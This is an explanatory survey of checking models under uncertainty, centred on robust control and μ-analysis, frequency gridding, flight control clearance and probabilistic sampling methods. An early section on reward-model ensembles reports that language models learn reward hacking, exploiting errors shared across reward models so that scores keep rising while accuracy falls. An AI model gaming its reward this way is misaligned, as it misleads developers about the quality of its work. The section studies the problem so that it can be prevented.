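Robotics researchers face the same limit with learned world models. They often train several copies that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training data, and use disagreement among the copies as a measure of uncertainty. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this with five copies. Disagreement correlated at 0.68 with the size of the error in situations typical of the task, but at only 0.03 when the actions were random. The measure worked where the models had relevant training data, but it is most needed for safety checks where they lack such data.

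*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found that disagreement also fails to track error in models whose copies all receive their input through the same fixed encoder. If the encoder discards some feature of the scene, no copy can use it, and none can distinguish its effects from random noise. The paper also describes a finding by Berger and colleagues that long predictions in another family of world models drift towards familiar situations, where the copies agree, even as they move further from what would really happen. If those situations are also rewarding, the models overestimate how well a plan will turn out.

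### Reward models and the search for shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive from a fixed distribution. That assumption fails when another system is searching for inputs that the models get wrong. This happens when language models are trained, because developers often score answers with a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences. The language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as *reward hacking*. An ensemble of reward models can keep answers that exploit one member's peculiar errors from scoring highly, but answers that exploit errors shared by all the members still will.

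Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking, based on experiments with synthetic preference labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real hacks. It also compared reward models that had gone through separate *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, with reward models that shared this stage and differed only in the final training on preferences. Separate pretraining helped more, as one would expect if many shared errors come from the first stage.

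Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that put several scoring heads on one shared network, adapt one network in several small ways, or average the parameters of different reward models. All three save computation, but the first two do so by sharing most of the network, so every member has the shared part's errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the distinction precise. If the reward models have no systematic bias, training on the average of n of them approaches the best achievable result, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If they share a bias, training converges just as reliably on whatever scores highest on the biased average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports much the same in practice, from training a model on mathematics problems with several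 language models as judges. The scores rose more smoothly than with one judge, but late in training they kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

Developers can instead train a model to maximize the lowest score that any reward function in a whole set would give, which does not depend on a few models happening to differ. *Helping or Herding?* notes that existing versions of this approach account for the limited amount of human preference data, but not for errors in what the networks learned during pretraining. If every reward function in the set relies on the same faulty representation, using the lowest score offers no protection against that fault.

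## Robust control: proofs over bounded parameters and omitted dynamics

Control engineers also prepare for the worst member of a set. They define the set by how large a model's errors could be, so it can include faults that nobody has thought of. In this method, called *robust control*, engineers choose a nominal model and bound how far the real system may depart from it at each frequency. They then gather everything unknown into a single block, written Δ (delta), and test whether any Δ within the bounds could make the system unstable. If none can, the controller stabilizes every model in the set.

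### A nominal model and a bound on its errors

The nominal model is usually *linear* and *time-invariant*. In a linear model, doubling the input doubles the response, and the responses to two inputs add up. In a time-invariant model, the same input produces the same response whenever it arrives. Such a model turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a shift in timing. Engineers record both changes in one complex number, G(jω), where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. Its magnitude is the *gain* and its angle is the *phase*. The tank's level changes at a rate of b times the valve command, so G(jω) = b/(jω). The level responds more to slow commands than to fast ones, and it lags by a quarter of a cycle at every frequency.

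Models tend to be good at predicting slow changes and poor at predicting fast ones, which is why engineers set the error bound by frequency. They write the real system as

G_real = G·(1 + WΔ),

where W(jω) is the largest relative error they expect at frequency ω, and Δ is any stable system whose gain never exceeds 1. Δ is a whole unknown system and not just an unknown number. It may contain a delay or a vibration, provided that its gain stays within the limit.

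### The small-gain theorem

Adding the controller K closes the loop. Engineers then redraw the diagram as two blocks, Δ and M, that feed each other, where M contains everything known. For a system with one input and one output, M = −WT, where T = GK/(1 + GK) is the nominal loop's response to a change of target.

The *small-gain theorem* states that if M and Δ are both stable and the product of their gains is below 1 at every frequency, the combined loop is stable. Intuitively, any disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop, so it dies out. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a lecture for working engineers, proves this with the Nyquist criterion. When both blocks are stable, the loop can be unstable only if the curve that −M(jω)Δ(jω) traces over all frequencies passes through or encircles −1. If the product of the gains is below 1, the curve stays inside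 the unit circle, so it can't reach or encircle −1. The proof doesn't use the phase of Δ, so it holds even when the phase is unknown.

The converse also holds. If the gain of M exceeds 1 at some frequency ω₀, then 1/M(jω₀) has magnitude below 1, and a suitable gain and delay together give a permitted Δ that equals 1/M(jω₀) at ω₀. A signal at that frequency then returns unchanged after each trip around the loop, so the oscillation never dies out. The test therefore fails only when the class contains a destabilizing member, which can be built this way.

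In NASA's example, the model is accurate to 10% for slow changes and gets steadily less accurate for faster ones. With a controller that responds at up to about 6 radians per second, the largest gain of WT is 0.3, so the errors could be 3.3 times as large as assumed without causing instability. A faster controller, at 30 radians per second, also appears stable by a wide margin on the nominal model, but it acts at frequencies where the model is poor, and WT reaches 1.4. The construction then produces a Δ of size 0.70, well within the bound, that makes the system oscillate indefinitely at 199 radians per second.

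### The tank with an unknown delay

Suppose that water takes some unknown time θ, at most τ minutes, to travel from the valve to the tank. A delay leaves the size of a sine wave alone and shifts its phase, which multiplies G by exp(−jωθ). The relative error is

|exp(−jωθ) − 1| = 2|sin(ωθ/2)| ≤ ωτ,

so an engineer can choose a W with gain ωτ. For the tank, T(jω) = bk/(jω + bk), where k is the controller's setting, and therefore

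|W(jω)T(jω)| = ωτ·bk / √(ω² + b²k²) < bkτ.

If bkτ is at most 1, the loop gain is below 1 at every frequency. If bkτ is strictly below 1, the gain stays below 1 by a margin even at very high frequencies, and the theorem then proves that the level settles for every delay up to τ. The engineer doesn't need to know b exactly either. If b is at most 3 and the delay is at most half a minute, any positive k below 2/3 works for every combination.

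The true limit for a pure delay is higher. An oscillation sustains itself if it comes back the same size after a total lag of half a cycle, because the controller's minus sign supplies the other half. For the tank, the gain bk/ω equals 1 at ω = bk. The tank lags by a quarter of a cycle, so the delay has to add another quarter, which it does when bkθ = π/2, or about 1.57. The level therefore settles for every delay up to τ exactly when bkτ is below 1.57, and in the numerical example k could be as high as 1.05.

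This gap between 1 and 1.57 is an example of *conservatism*, the difference between what a proof method can certify and what is true of the class. Part of the gap comes from using ωτ, which overstates the error that a delay causes at high frequencies. Using the exact size of the error raises the certified limit to about 1.48. The rest arises because the bound allows an error of a given size to have any phase, whereas a delay produces only certain combinations of size and phase.

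In return, the certificate covers systems that nobody listed. Suppose that there is no delay, but the valve is sluggish and the flow approaches its commanded value exponentially with time constant θ. This *first-order lag* multiplies G by 1/(1 + jωθ), and the relative error is

ωθ / √(1 + ω²θ²) ≤ ωτ.

It lies within the same bound, so the same proof applies. The proof also covers any chain of delays and lags whose times add up to at most τ. Simulating delays of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 minutes would give no result for any of these cases.

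The class also includes valves that push the flow the wrong way before correcting it. If bkτ is even slightly above 1, one of these destabilizes the tank, so the limit of 1 is exact for the class. It is conservative only if an engineer can rule out such valves and consider delays alone.

### Putting every unknown in one block

Engineers can reduce an aircraft with many unknowns in different places to two blocks, one for the known parts and one, Δ, for the unknowns. They cut each unknown out of the diagram and label the signals that went into and came out of it. For a tank with b between 1 and 3, they would write b = 2 + δ₁, with δ₁ between −1 and 1, so that a command u produces a known flow 2u plus an unknown flow δ₁u. The delay contributes a second unknown, Δ₂, and Δ becomes a matrix with δ₁ and Δ₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

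Let z be the signals that enter Δ, w the signals that leave it, d the outside inputs, such as wind, and y the outputs. Then

z = M₁₁w + M₁₂d, y = M₂₁w + M₂₂d, w = Δz,

and eliminating z and w gives

y = [M₂₂ + M₂₁Δ(I − M₁₁Δ)⁻¹M₁₂]·d.

This is the *linear fractional form*. The nominal system is stable, so all four blocks of M are stable and only the inverse can cause instability. *Robust Stability* (Frazzoli, 2011) therefore reduces the problem to the loop between M₁₁ and Δ. As Δ grows from zero, that loop first loses stability when det(I − M₁₁Δ) = 0 at some frequency, which is the matrix version of a signal returning unchanged after going around the loop.

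The form can represent any model whose coefficients are ratios of polynomials in the unknown parameters, but a parameter may have to appear in Δ several times. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (μ)* (2025) includes a model of a vibrating structure with uncertain natural frequency and damping. The frequency appears three times on the diagonal of Δ and the damping appears once.

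### The structured singular value

The small-gain theorem also works for matrices, with the gain replaced by σ̄, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. But it then treats every entry of Δ as free, when the engineer knows that most of them are zero. As Mannchen and Bates, in *Improved Computation of Mixed μ Bounds for Flight Control Law Analysis*, explain, the test considers combinations that cannot occur, and the result is too pessimistic. John Doyle, one of the authors of *Feedback Control Theory*, introduced the *structured singular value* in 1982 to deal with this. Writing M for M₁₁ at one frequency,

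μ(M) = 1 / min{σ̄(Δ) : Δ has the given structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0},

and μ(M) = 0 if no such Δ exists. The loop is stable for every permitted Δ of size up to 1 exactly when the peak of μ over all frequencies is below 1. If the peak is 0.5, the unknowns could be twice as large as assumed before any permitted combination caused instability. When Δ has no structure, μ is just σ̄(M).

A two-channel example from NASA shows how much the structure of Δ can matter. The second command strongly affects the first output, but the first command doesn't affect the second output. At one radian per second, the diagonal entries of M have size 0.7 and the cross term has size 5. If Δ is a full matrix, it can leak part of the first command into the second channel, and the cross term multiplies that leak by 5. A 20% leak with its sign reversed is enough to make the system oscillate indefinitely. The smallest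 destabilizing Δ has size 0.196.

Now suppose that each channel has its own error and nothing leaks between them. Δ is then diagonal, and

det(I − MΔ) = (1 − m₁δ₁)(1 − m₂δ₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the diagonal entries of M. The cross term has dropped out, and neither factor can reach zero until a channel is off by 100%. The structure thus raises the tolerable error from about 20% to 100%, with the same controller and the same hardware. This is a real gain only if leaks are physically impossible, which NASA leaves to the engineer to decide.

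The same calculation can prove claims about performance, such as that no disturbance produces an error more than a given number of times its own size. Engineers add a fictitious unknown that feeds the error back into the disturbance, and the claim holds for the whole class exactly when the enlarged loop is stable. In another of NASA's examples, the nominal system amplifies its input by a factor of at most 1.13, but the worst member of the class amplifies it by about 2.16.

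### Upper bounds prove and lower bounds refute

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every problem unless P = NP. Mannchen and Bates report that exact methods for real parameters could handle a Δ with at most about 11 rows. Engineers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on μ instead.

The upper bound comes from measuring the signals of each channel in new units. This replaces M with DMD⁻¹, where D is a matrix of conversion factors that leaves any Δ with the given structure unchanged. The same Δs still destabilize the loop, so σ̄ of the new matrix is an upper bound on μ for every choice of D. It can be much smaller than σ̄ of M, and a computer searches for the D that gives the lowest bound. In the system with two channels, new units can shrink the cross term from 5 to almost zero, which lowers the bound at that frequency to 0.7. *Summary and conclusions*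 (Lall, 2001) gives conditions under which the lowest bound equals μ, one of which is that Δ consists of at most three separate complex blocks.

A lower bound comes from finding an actual Δ that destabilizes the loop. If the upper bound is below 1 at every frequency, the engineers have a proof that the whole class is stable. If a lower bound exceeds 1, they have a counterexample. If the upper bound is above 1 and the lower bound is below 1, they don't know whether the whole class is stable.

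For the vibrating structure, NASA compares two controllers. One responds weakly at all high frequencies, and the other contains a *notch*, a filter that cancels the vibration at its expected frequency of 13 radians per second. Both work on the nominal model. The bounds show that the first controller stays stable when the natural frequency and damping are off by as much as 63%, but the notch controller only up to 3.7%. The software also returns a counterexample for the notch controller, a structure that vibrates at 12.5 radians per second.

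When the bounds are far apart, engineers can split the parameter ranges into smaller pieces and bound μ on each piece, a method called *branch and bound*. Roos, Döll and Biannic (2012), in *Flight Control Laws*, did this for an airliner with four uncertain parameters describing its fuel levels, payload and centre of gravity. These parameters filled 95 places on the diagonal of Δ. The initial bounds differed by about 40%, and the upper bound was above 1. Splitting the ranges until the gap fell below 15% proved stability for every loading. Computing time usually grows exponentially with the number of real parameters, but they reduced it by dropping frequencies they had already cleared.

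Parameters such as mass and damping are real numbers, but unmodeled dynamics shift phase and so need complex ones. Treating a real parameter as complex is safe but can be very conservative. For example, if instability requires 1 + δ² = 0, no real δ can cause it, but δ = j can. Keeping the parameters real also causes difficulties. *Robustness margin need not be a continuous function of the problem data* (Barmish, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1990) showed that the tolerable error can jump when the nominal parameters change slightly, so a tiny mistake in the nominal model may greatly change the answer. Lower bounds are also harder to find. *Real Mu Analysis*, in MathWorks' 2026 documentation for the engineering software MATLAB, gives the example of a transport aircraft with 14 uncertain coefficients. A standard algorithm returns a lower bound of zero at most frequencies, which means only that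 the search found no counterexample. Using a slower algorithm or adding a little complex uncertainty to each parameter gives better bounds.

### What the proof assumes

The proof applies to the real system only if that system is close to linear. The tank's valve has a maximum opening, so when the level is far off target, doubling the command does not double the flow. The proof covers small errors around the target but not this case.

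Time-invariance matters because a system can be stable for every fixed value of a parameter but unstable when the parameter varies. For example, a swing comes to rest whether the child on it stands or squats, but goes higher if the child alternates between the two at the right moments. Lall shows that the upper bound also covers unknowns that change over time if engineers use the same conversion factors at every frequency. This usually raises the bound, so fewer controllers pass.

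The bounds have to be right too, and they often come from a few models. *dkpy* (Adams, Dahdah and Forbes, 2025) describes an open-source package that takes a set of sample models, calculates how far each one departs from the nominal model at each frequency, and fits a W that covers them all. The paper's demonstration uses 40 versions of an aircraft's actuators. A μ test can then prove stability for everything within the bound, but whether the next actuator off the production line falls within it depends on how representative the 40 were.

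Finally, the model has to put the unknowns in the right places. A common test varies one channel at a time and keeps the others at their nominal values. The system with two channels passes this test, tolerating any increase in gain or a delay of up to 1.57 seconds in either channel, even though a leak of 20% between the channels destabilizes it. NASA says that varying one channel at a time is "rarely, if ever, a good model for uncertainty". The property has to be chosen just as carefully. A constant leak in the tank doesn't affect stability, so every proof in this section would still hold even if the level missed its target.

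### How a frequency grid can undo the proof

The proof requires μ to be below 1 at every frequency. Because there are infinitely many frequencies, the usual shortcut is to compute the bounds on a grid of, say, 50 or 100. This checks only the frequencies on the grid, so it doesn't prove the property for the whole class. If μ has a narrow peak between two grid frequencies, the check misses it.

When the uncertain parameters are real, a plot of μ against frequency can have peaks of zero width. MathWorks' *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins* gives the example of a unit mass on a unit spring, with uncertain damping c between 0 and 2. The system stops being stable when c reaches 0, and it then oscillates at exactly one radian per second. At any other frequency, no real value of c can sustain an oscillation, so μ is zero. If μ is computed on a grid of 40 frequencies that omits this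 one, the result implies that the uncertainty could be over 5,000 times larger without causing instability, when the correct factor is 1. A denser grid doesn't help unless it contains that exact frequency.

The same thing has happened with a realistic aircraft model. In *On the Computation of the Maximal Structured Singular Value for Aeronautical Applications*, Halton and Hayes analysed a civil transport aircraft with 14 aerodynamic coefficients, each uncertain by 12%. On a grid of 75 frequencies, the upper bound peaked at 0.9992, just below the limit of 1, which seemed to prove stability. They then found a combination of coefficients that gave a μ of 1.1034 at a frequency between the grid points. The model could therefore become unstable with errors of about 11%, within the range that the grid had seemed to prove safe. Adding points arbitrarily doesn't always help. For a model of the Harrier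 jump jet, Mannchen and Bates found that 100 grid points gave a less accurate peak than 50, because the new grid didn't contain the old one and missed the peak by more.

One remedy is to certify intervals of frequency instead of single frequencies. Roos and colleagues compute an upper bound at one frequency, raise it slightly, and then calculate the whole interval over which the raised bound remains valid. They repeat this until the intervals cover the entire range. MATLAB has used a method of this kind since 2016, according to MathWorks' *How is it guaranteed that ROBSTAB finds the worst-case stability margin* (2019). For the mass on the spring, MATLAB returns the correct answer of 1.

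Another way to cover a whole range of frequencies in a single calculation is to treat frequency as one more unknown parameter in Δ, as Halton and Hayes do. But this parameter appears once for every internal variable of the model, which can make Δ enormous. Engineers can also add a little unmodeled dynamics to each real parameter. This widens the peaks, so a frequency grid is more reliable, though it still isn't a proof. With 5% added to the damping, MathWorks still gets a misleading 2.36 from 40 frequencies, but gets 1.003 from 200. Certified intervals seem clearly preferable where the software can compute them, because the result then holds at every frequency.

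### Robust control in 2025 and 2026

Roos and colleagues called μ-analysis "close to mature" in 2012, and it is now a standard tool in aerospace. *H∞ Optimal Navigation in the Cislunar Space with LFT Models* (2025) reports that the European Space Agency uses models in linear fractional form to design and validate spacecraft attitude control. The tools are also becoming easier to obtain. *dkpy* is a free alternative to MATLAB for some problems, though it handles only complex unknowns and still checks a grid of frequencies. A grid is less risky for complex unknowns than for real ones because their peaks are smooth.

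Parameters that are repeated many times remain a problem. In *Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library*, Sanfedino, Alazard and colleagues (2023) analyze a satellite with rotating solar panels whose angle appears 32 times in Δ. MATLAB couldn't compute the bounds for the pointing accuracy requirement. A French research toolbox put μ between 0.9999 and 1.2092, which leaves the requirement undecided. For the stability margin requirement, neither program could find an upper bound for the full set of unknowns, so the researchers ran the analysis at 72 fixed panel angles, five degrees apart. They still found cases that slightly broke the requirement and that the design software's own search had missed. But they had checked only 72 angles instead of covering every angle, just as a frequency grid checks only selected frequencies.

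A μ test can also show where a design falls short. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) describes a controller that has to cope with failing actuators on a drone that changes between hovering and forward flight. The conditions for robust stability and performance held at most design points but failed at or near hover.

*A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs* (2025) extends μ to systems whose state is spread over space, such as the temperature along a rod. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) estimates a lower bound on μ from experiments on the system, without a nominal model. The bound could show that a system is fragile, but it can't prove that the system is safe. *Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification on Manifolds with Applications in Spacecraft Attitude Control*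 (2026) analyzes nonlinear systems without using linear models. Sum-of-squares methods look for a function, similar to energy, that always decreases as the system moves. They prove that it decreases by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. The paper uses these methods to prove stability from almost any starting orientation, including for a satellite in a very low orbit, where the thin air exerts a torque.

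Some knowledge about a system doesn't fit into the structure of Δ. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (2025) considers a satellite for which certain combinations of parameters would violate a physical constraint on its mass. Current robust control tools can't exclude these combinations because the constraint is nonlinear, so the paper searches for the worst permitted combination. A search can produce a counterexample, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

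*Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements* (2025) moves further from worst-case design, on a satellite with 43 uncertain parameters. A controller designed for the worst combination of parameter values may sacrifice a lot of performance to guard against a case that is extremely unlikely. The paper instead minimizes the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Unlike a μ test, which needs only the range of each parameter, this calculation needs a probability distribution for each one. The paper assumes truncated bell curves for 42 of the parameters and a uniform distribution for the other.

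## Corner cases, random samples and proofs in flight control clearance

Before an aircraft flies with a new controller, its makers must show the authorities that the controller works throughout the *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, altitudes and angles at which the aircraft may fly. Engineers call this *clearance*. It is especially demanding for fighters, because designers often make them unstable to gain performance, and an unstable aircraft can't fly without its controller. Researchers have tried checks of a few models, random sampling and μ-analysis on the same or very similar clearance problems, so their results can be compared.

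*µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual practice in European industry. Engineers know only a range for parameters such as the aircraft's moment of inertia, centre of gravity and aerodynamic coefficients, so they test every combination of the smallest and largest values. If the ranges are the sides of a box, these combinations are its corners, and five parameters give 2⁵ = 32 corners. The engineers repeat the test at selected points of the flight envelope and restrict flight wherever the aircraft fails the test. This method checks a few models systematically, but it can miss a worst case that lies inside the box or between the selected flight conditions.

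### The Harrier study

Bates and colleagues compared the corner check with μ-analysis on a detailed model of an experimental Harrier jump jet. They studied its pitch control at seven flight conditions, from 200 knots down to hover. The five uncertain parameters were the centre of gravity, the moment of inertia and three aerodynamic coefficients, which could each be off by 20%.

One criterion limits how fast a disturbance may grow. The aircraft met it at all seven conditions, and the two methods found almost identical worst cases. At 200 knots, the slowest oscillation died away very gradually at the worst corner, but at the combination μ-analysis found just inside that corner, it grew, taking about two and a half hours to double. The criterion allows such slow growth, and a difference this small could be numerical error.

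The other criterion concerns the *stability margin*, which is how much the gain or phase around the loop could change before the aircraft became unstable. Engineers plot the loop's gain against its phase and require the curve to stay out of a region around the point of instability. At 110, 90 and 60 knots, the worst combination was not at a corner, and its curve came closer to that region than the corner check had indicated. In the worst combination at 110 knots, all three aerodynamic coefficients were at or very near their maximum, but the inertia and centre of gravity, the second and third most influential of the five parameters, were near the middle of their ranges. An extreme value need not be the worst one, just as a footbridge may shake most when people walk at a moderate pace that matches its natural frequency.

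Bates and colleagues also varied the gain and phase in all the control loops at once. At 90 knots, μ-analysis gave margins of 13.97 dB (a factor of about 5) and 37.86°, compared with 15.5 dB (a factor of about 6) and 41.2° from the corner method. Part of this gap arises because μ-analysis lets each loop vary separately, while the corner method applies the same change to every loop and tests only the corners of the forbidden region.

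But the μ-analysis also used an elliptical forbidden region slightly larger than the standard one, which by itself lowers the margins. Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen, in *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using µ-Analysis Techniques*, report testing both shapes with μ-analysis at 150 knots. The ellipse gave margins of 4.18 dB and 41.2°, which are 7% and 8% lower than the 4.5 dB and 44.8° from the standard shape. The gap between the two methods at 90 knots was 10% and 8%. If the shape matters about as much at both speeds, it explains most of that gap. The worst cases inside the box are better evidence against the corner check.

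The μ-analysis also relied on a simplification. Moving the centre of gravity changes the linear model that fits the aircraft's small movements, but Bates and colleagues used the same linearization for every parameter value. In simulations, their model matched the full nonlinear one well at the nominal values but less well at random ones. A μ bound therefore holds for a class of linear models that differs somewhat from the class of possible Harriers. Bates and colleagues also saw no clear way to include a range of speeds or angles of attack in the class, so the proof covered the five parameters at only seven flight conditions.

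### Too many corners

Each new parameter doubles the number of corners, so engineers leave out parameters that seem less important. In *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, Varga studied the consequences for another fighter model in the same European project. With six parameters, a corner check of one control loop took about seven hours on a 400 MHz computer. With all 15, it would have taken about 500 times as long, or nearly five months. Varga instead used an optimization program that searches for worse results by repeatedly adjusting the parameters. It handled all 15 in about 15 hours.

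With six parameters, the search and the corner check cleared almost the same flight conditions for this loop. With all 15, the search found many more conditions at which the aircraft failed. Leaving out parameters seems to have hidden more failures than testing only the corners did, although many of the worst cases lay inside the box. On one handling criterion, however, Varga's standard search did somewhat worse than the corner check, partly because of numerical errors.

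### What random draws support

Random sampling copes better with many parameters. Suppose that engineers draw n models independently at random from the class and that all of them pass. If a fraction p of the class fails, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude that at most a fraction ε fails, with a chance of at most δ of reaching this conclusion when it is false, they need

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

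For ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, n is 1,375. The number of uncertain parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a class with 15 of them needs no more draws than a class with five. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC*, use a bound of this kind to estimate worst-case performance. With the same n, at most a fraction ε of the class performs worse than the worst model drawn, with probability at least 1 − δ.

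| Random draws, all of which pass | Largest failing fraction, 95% confidence | Largest failing fraction, error chance one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 94% |
| 32 | 9% | 35% |
| 1,375 | 0.22% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.46% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.014% |

If some of the models fail, engineers can still estimate the failing fraction, but they need more draws. Chamanbaz and colleagues use the Chernoff bound, which requires n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) draws to get within ε of the true fraction. For an accuracy of one percentage point and the same δ, that is 72,544 draws.

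A "fraction of the class" means a probability under the distribution from which the engineers drew the models. If this distribution rarely produces the conditions that the aircraft will meet, the result may be of little use. The draws must also be random, because otherwise (1 − p)ⁿ is not the probability that all n models pass. Five hand-picked models that all pass therefore don't support even the weak claim that at most 45% of the class fails. The Harrier's 32 corners don't support such a claim either, whereas 32 random passes would have supported a limit of 9%. Corners can still be a better place to look for a counterexample, since extreme values often cause problems.

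*Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) combines several of these methods to clear a solar-powered aircraft with a 27-metre wingspan at the German Aerospace Center. After tests on a grid of flight conditions, an optimization program searched for the worst combinations of gusts, flight conditions and aerodynamic errors. It found cases that broke three limits, including a load factor of 2.39 g where the limit was 2 g. Weiser then fixed the aerodynamic errors and balance at their nominal values and at each of the three worst combinations, and ran 3,000 simulations with random gusts and flight conditions for each of these four settings. None went beyond the worst values from the search, which limits how often anything worse is likely to happen. Weiser chose 3,000 runs to show that a failure probability is below 0.1%, which agrees with the table at 95% confidence.

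### Designing with random draws

The formula for n assumes that the engineers fixed the controller before drawing the models. If they adjust it until it passes on 1,375 particular models, the passes are weaker evidence, like the marks of a student who has seen the exam questions. The *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in the mid-2000s, corrects for this. Engineers draw N models at random and choose the best design that meets the requirements on all of them. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the chance that it fails on more than a fraction ε of the class is at most

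∑ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i models out of N. With d = 1 this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, as for a fixed controller. With ten adjustable numbers, ε = 1% and an error chance of one in a million, it requires about 3,260 draws instead of 1,375. A simpler rule that always suffices is N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), which gives 4,764.

The bound works because only a few of the models determine the design. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) discusses these *support scenarios*, the models whose removal would change the answer. A problem is convex here if, whenever two designs satisfy the requirement for a given model, any average of the two does too. Such a problem has at most d support scenarios, so the other models act much like fresh tests. The other usual assumptions, listed in *Sequential Randomized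 Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013), are that a solution exists for every possible set of draws and is unique. Where the scenario approach is unsuitable, engineers can propose a design, test it on new random models and revise it if it fails.

Chamanbaz and colleagues compared the scenario approach with worst-case design on DEMETER, a French satellite with four long flexible appendages. For a model with all three axes and two of the appendages, the scenario design limited the amplification of disturbances to 3.3, and the worst-case design limited it to 8.1. But they set ε at 10%, so amplification could exceed 3.3 for up to a tenth of the class. Some of the improvement may come from this allowance and some from avoiding the conservatism of the worst-case calculation, but the two figures alone don't show how much comes from each.

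### Dividing the class into safe, unsafe and undecided parts

Random sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If one model in 100,000 fails, 1,375 draws have only a 1.4% chance of including a failing model, and even 100,000 draws have a 37% chance of including none. A μ test covers the whole class, but a single very improbable model is enough to make a controller fail it.

Rejecting controllers for this reason doesn't always make the aircraft safer. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) argue in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* that probabilistic methods may lead to safer designs than worst-case methods. This could happen, for example, because μ measures how close the nearest failing model is, but not how many models fail. If the real errors can exceed the assumed ranges, a controller with a few failing models nearby may fail less often than one with many failing models slightly further away.

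*Probabilistic μ-analysis* combines the two approaches by proving limits on the probability of failure. As Evain, Casati and colleagues (2023) explain in *Attitude Control Laws Validation Through Probabilistic µ-Analysis*, the software uses branch and bound to split the class into smaller and smaller boxes. It tests the model at the centre of each box to decide whether to try to prove the entire box stable or unstable. It stops when it has classified every box or the rest are too small to matter.

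The tank whose level a controller corrects once a minute shows how this works. Its level settles when bk is between 0 and 2. Suppose that k = 0.45 and that b is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5. The level settles at b = 3, the centre, but not over the whole range, so the range has to be cut in half. Everything from 1 to 3 is safe. Cutting the upper half again shows that 3 to 4 is safe, and one more cut shows that 4.5 to 5 is unsafe. At this point 75% of the class is proved safe, 12.5% is proved unsafe, and the 12.5% between 4 and 4.5 is undecided. In general,

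P(proved unsafe) ≤ P(failure) ≤ P(proved unsafe) + P(undecided),

so the probability of failure is between 12.5% and 25%. Another cut lowers the upper limit to 18.75%, and further cuts bring both limits closer to the true value of 13.9%. These limits are certain for the given class and distribution, unlike a sampling result, which always has some chance of error.

Roos, Biannic and Evain, in *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ* (2022), applied the method to a model of a satellite with sloshing fuel and flexible solar panels. Seventeen of its parameters could each be off by 11%. With the nominal parameters, the largest amplification of a disturbance into pointing error was 0.0101. In 100,000 random samples, which took about 22 minutes, the largest was 0.0111. A search based on µ then took nine seconds to find a combination that gave 0.0289, at a frequency that matched none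 of the sloshing or panel vibrations. For a steady disturbance at that frequency, the pointing error was about 15 times that of the worst random sample.

Probabilistic μ-analysis could then determine whether this case was likely enough to matter. In about 100 seconds, it proved that amplification around that frequency stayed below 0.0101 in 99.999% of the class. The remaining 0.001% was undecided. The search had already found a bad combination, but the bad region was too small to fill any of the boxes, so the software had not proved any part of the class unsafe.

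The 0.001% limit assumes that every value in each range is equally likely. When Roos and colleagues instead assumed bell curves centred on the nominal values, the limit fell to about one in 56 million, and with narrower curves to about one in 77 billion. They didn't have to repeat the proofs, because only the probabilities of the boxes changed. The proofs establish which boxes are safe, but the probability of the remaining boxes depends on the assumed distributions, which need their own evidence. The calculation also assumes that the parameters are independent, so it could badly understate the risk if one manufacturing fault shifts several of them together.

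The model also left out some physics. Roos and colleagues held the frequency and damping of the sloshing fuel constant, as μ-analysis required, although both change as the satellite moves. They assumed that the manoeuvres never pushed the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, to their limits.

Computing time depends less on the total number of parameters than on how many have a strong influence, since the software cuts the box mainly along those. For a hard-disk drive model with 23 parameters, the software took 19 seconds to reduce the undecided part to 1%. For a missile model with only four parameters, 8% was still undecided after seven seconds, and reducing that to 2% took almost two minutes.

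Evain and colleagues tested the tools on Microcarb, a French satellite for measuring carbon dioxide, whose engineers had already checked many parameter combinations by the usual method. For the mode that controls the satellite during orbit changes, μ-analysis put the worst gain margin between 13.1 and 13.4 dB in about 17 seconds, and the upper figure matched the project's result. The project had expected the worst case at the lowest vibration frequency and damping. μ-analysis found a slightly different combination, but neither parameter affected the margin much. Checking individual combinations had therefore given the right answer here, although the engineers couldn't have known this from that check alone. To get reasonable results, Evain and colleagues had to limit the analysis to frequencies around the one that was critical for the nominal satellite. They also fixed the solar panel at its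 worst angle, so the result depends on having chosen the frequency range and the angle correctly.

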